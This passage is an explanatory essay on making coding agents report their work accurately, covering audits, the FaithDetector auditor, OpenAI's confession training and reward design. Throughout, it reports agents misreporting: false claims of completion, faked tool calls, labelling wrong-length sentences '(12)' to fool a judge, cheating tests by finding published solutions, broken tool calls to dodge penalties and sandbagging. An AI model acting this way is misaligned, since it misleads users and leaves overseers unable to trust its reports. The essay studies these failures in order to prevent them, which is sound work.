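A company can also choose better which reports to audit. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If 30% of a product's reports admitted unfinished work, a company that skipped those could audit 14% of the rest for the cost of auditing 10% of all reports. It should still check a few admissions, in case the agent learns which wording avoids an audit.

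Some audits need little or no judgement. For example, Smyth and colleagues automatically checked which files an agent had opened. A similar check could have caught a case in *AgentSWE*, where GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program file that differed from every version it had run.

These checks rely on a record that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a scorer to inspect their records. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

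Even a perfect record won't reveal a fault that the agent never triggered, so somebody has to run the software to find it. Anthropic built an evaluator agent that clicks through a finished application and tests its endpoints and database. At first, it found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it more reliable, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. The full system, which also included a planning agent, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, though it attempted a much larger application. Anthropic found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work, which is a reason not to let agents audit themselves.

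### FaithDetector and its limits as a reward

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, an automatic auditor that uses GPT-6 Astra to check a work report against the record of everything that came before it. It picks out the claims that can be checked and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found in challenged reports, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code.

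In the baseline, the same model received the same material and a simple question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The comparison covers 2,356 claims in 409 reports from SWE-chat.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

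An F1 score combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's lead was about 13 percentage points.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the baseline did not. In another report, FaithDetector wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but nobody had checked that it was there.

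Such false alarms matter more if the detector's output is used as a reward. FaithDetector flagged about 2% of faithful claims. If its errors are independent, an accurate report with six claims has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. An agent that lost reward for every alarm could get more reward by writing short, vague reports.

The alarms would also become less reliable as agents improved. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If training reduced that to 2% and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only 44% of its alarms would be correct. A company could have a person or a second model confirm an alarm before it affected the reward. This would cost more but help protect accurate reports from false alarms.

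Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that simulated tool outputs learned to add assurances of success, which raised a judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate. They have not tested whether training on FaithDetector's output makes reports more faithful. A company that trained on it would need separate human audits, since a rising detector score could mean either better reports or better evasion.

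### Scoring the report separately from the work

The company could score the work and the report separately, instead of using an audit to add a penalty to a reward that still combines the code and the wording. In the migration of ten endpoints, the work would get the same score with either report, but only report B would get full credit for accuracy.

Yang and colleagues propose testing such a scoring system by holding the work fixed and comparing three reports on it. For the migration, the reports might be "all ten endpoints work", "eight work and two fail at the login check", and "none of the endpoints should be relied on yet". The work score should be the same for all three, and the report score should favour the second. The third report is needed because a scorer that checks only for false claims can reward an agent for withdrawing true ones.

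Partial credit for the work does not by itself favour accurate reports. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving positive rewards for meaningful progress in failed attempts, which lets a coding model learn from work that would otherwise score zero. An assistant could earn such credit for the eight working endpoints, but it would earn the same credit whether or not its report was accurate.

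OpenAI has tried a stronger separation called confession training, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first gives its normal answer, then receives a system message asking for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

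OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused, for example by an ambiguous instruction, or had not noticed its mistake.

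In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task required sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which led the judge to mark them as correct. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

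*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can be better rewarded for admitting a trick in its confession than for lying about it, even when the trick itself was rewarded. If an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission that points to the trick is easy to verify and should succeed more often.

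*being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises the objection that an admission points the judge to a specific fault, while a statement that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the work itself. A model that learned which faults the judge overlooks could deny them without being caught.

Barak and colleagues later compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed an objective, rather than that it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

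Confession training does not require labels of what the model did, so OpenAI could add it to ordinary training tasks. But it leaves the reward for the completion report unchanged. An agent could tell the user that all ten endpoints work and then confess to the company that two fail. The company could pass the warning on or use confessions to decide which reports to audit. But if it lowered the main reward whenever the agent confessed, training would again discourage confessions.

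It is also uncertain whether honesty learned in one setting carries over to another. The GPT-5.6 models still misled users on OverclaimBench after OpenAI had begun rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. But *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models' behaviour beyond the areas used in training. The paper's benchmarks cover beneficial behaviour in general, so they do not establish whether completion reports would improve too.

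### Treating requests to finish disclosed work as neutral

An easier change is to have the model that labels users' replies check whether a reply reveals something the agent had hidden. If report B names two broken endpoints and the user writes "please finish them", the model would label the reply neutral because the agent had already disclosed the problem.

In the worked example, this raises the candid report's score from −0.5 to 0. The detection rate needed to deter false reports falls from 75% to 50%, and the share of reports the company must audit falls from 58% to about 17%. The change requires only a few extra lines in the judge's instructions and a human check that the judge applies them correctly.

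The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* treats a restated request as an implied rejection, so its judge would need an explicit exception for replies about problems the agent had already disclosed. If the agent disclosed two broken endpoints and the user finds a third, the reply should still count as negative. The company also needs to keep scoring the work itself. Otherwise, an agent could migrate three of ten endpoints, accurately list the other seven and stop without penalty. Methods such as Span-KTO train the model to imitate neutral rounds, so labelling such a round neutral would also teach it to stop early. Nobody has published a test of this labelling rule.

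### Needless admissions and less effort

Any reward for admitting failure could lead agents to report faults that don't exist or to give up sooner. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found both problems in small models.

Two code models were trained to judge whether a short Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward *b*, even if the function had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned *r* only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, answering "buggy" earns *pr* on average, so that answer has the higher expected reward when *pr*/*b* is above 1.

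No model trained above that ratio ended up calling nearly every buggy program correct. At a ratio of 2, the models still recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them. The habit of answering "buggy" had spread to correct programs, even though it earned no reward there because a correct program has no input on which it fails. Requiring evidence for an admission is therefore not enough if the reward for admitting a bug is too large.

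Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it for answering "I don't know". When that reward was far enough above the average reward for attempting an answer, the model ended up attempting at most a fifth of the problems.

The same thing could happen to an agent deciding whether to repair the two endpoints. Suppose another attempt reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, success earns 1, and after a failure the agent gives whichever report earns more. The table gives the chance of success above which trying again increases the agent's expected reward.

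| Change | False report earns | Candid report earns | Trying again pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | −0.50 | 25% |
| 10% audits | 0.08 | −0.50 | 22% |
| 10% audits, penalty of 2.3 | −0.52 | −0.50 | 13% |
| 10% audits, candid score of 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 20% audits, disclosed work neutral | −0.04 | 0 | 20% |
| 10% audits, candid score of 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 40% |

Combining audits with a modest reward for candour gives the agent slightly more reason to keep working than it had at the start, because a false report is no longer such an easy alternative. A generous reward reduces its reason to keep working. The higher penalty preserves effort best, but it also increases the harm from each false alarm.

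The company can check for needless admissions by giving the agent tasks it is known to complete and counting how often it reports faults that don't exist. Confession training appears to have caused few needless admissions. Barak and colleagues found that when the model had not misbehaved, it usually said so or did not raise the matter, and that training barely changed this.

A large reward for honesty may be needed only at first. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov began with a large reward for honest answers, then reduced it below the level at which honesty normally collapsed. These models gave the honest answer in at least 67% of the relevant cases. Models trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered to at most 47%. However, the honest answers in that task came with proofs that a program could check, and many statements about unfinished software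 have no such proof.

### Keeping failed cases and watching for sudden changes

None of these rewards will work as intended if the agent can remove its failures from the data. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, so Cursor had to start counting those calls as failures. The general rule is to keep failed, malformed and abandoned attempts in the data unless the agent could not have caused the problem.

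Some failures come from the training environment. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, records an incomplete project installation as a set-up failure instead of giving the agent zero reward. Otherwise, training would penalise the agent for a fault in the test machine. But an agent might learn to cause set-up failures, so the company should track how often they occur and whether they cluster on hard tasks.

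Monitoring caught the fall in Composer's editing rate. It also helped the Qwen Team, whose agents were trained with test-based rewards and had learned to pass tests by cheating, for example by finding the published solution. After the team added a judge of task quality and monitored the agents' actions, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

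A company could track the share of completion reports in which the agent admits to unfinished work. A sudden fall might mean that the agent finishes more jobs or that it hides more failures, so the company would have to audit samples of reports from before and after the fall.

### Turning complaints into tests

Cursor already turns complaints into evaluations and training tasks, and a company could use the same method to test whether an agent's reports are accurate. If several users complain about false reports on migrations, engineers can build a migration task with two faults that are hard to repair. Because the engineers know which endpoints fail, they can score the report against the facts rather than by the user's mood.

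OpenAI took a similar approach after incidents with a model designed for long tasks. It paused internal use of the model and built adversarial tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely once it was back in use. The failures included unwanted actions taken without permission, so this is evidence for the method in general, not for its effect on the accuracy of reports.

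Building good tests takes engineers' time, and random audits would be needed to find the failures that users never noticed. The company should also keep some tests out of training. Otherwise, it will not know whether the agent has become more accurate or has only learned the test cases.

### Trying report styles on real and simulated users

To set a reward for candour, a company needs to know how much its current signals penalise candour. It could have the agent write two accurate reports on the same finished work. One might open with the unfinished parts, and the other might mention them at the end. The product would then show each user one of the two at random. Any difference in ratings, complaints or kept code would come from the report, since the code was final before either report was written. The company should also measure how many users go on to find the unfinished parts, because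 a report can get better ratings by making its warning easier to miss.

Such a trial takes time and exposes some users to the less useful report. Simulated users could narrow the options first. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replays recorded coding sessions with a new agent. A language model infers from the recording what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what prompted each request. During the replay, it checks the new agent's work against these inferences and writes replies in the user's style.

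The simulated replies moderately resemble those of real users. A judge model scored their similarity at 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three replies in a row. Sixteen users also reviewed replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them.

The simulator was better at comparing agents. Kim and colleagues told one agent to avoid actions that the real user had objected to, and another to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them won 66.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. But in about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested.

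The simulator is currently a poor test of false reports because of two assumptions. It assumes that the user reads every tool call and its result, but a real user may read only the final message. It also assumes that the original user accepted anything they did not object to, so a false report that fooled them could become part of the standard for judging new agents. To compare report styles, researchers would have to hide some of the tool calls from the simulated user and check the original work for unnoticed faults.

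The score would also have to change. It multiplies the share of goals met by (real user's later messages + 1) / (simulated user's later messages + 1). Suppose the real user sent three messages after the opening request. If the simulated user also sends three and the agent leaves two of ten endpoints broken, the replay scores 0.8 × 4/4 = 0.8. If a candid report prompts the simulated user to send a fourth message and the agent then repairs both endpoints, the replay scores 1 × 4/5, which is also 0.8.
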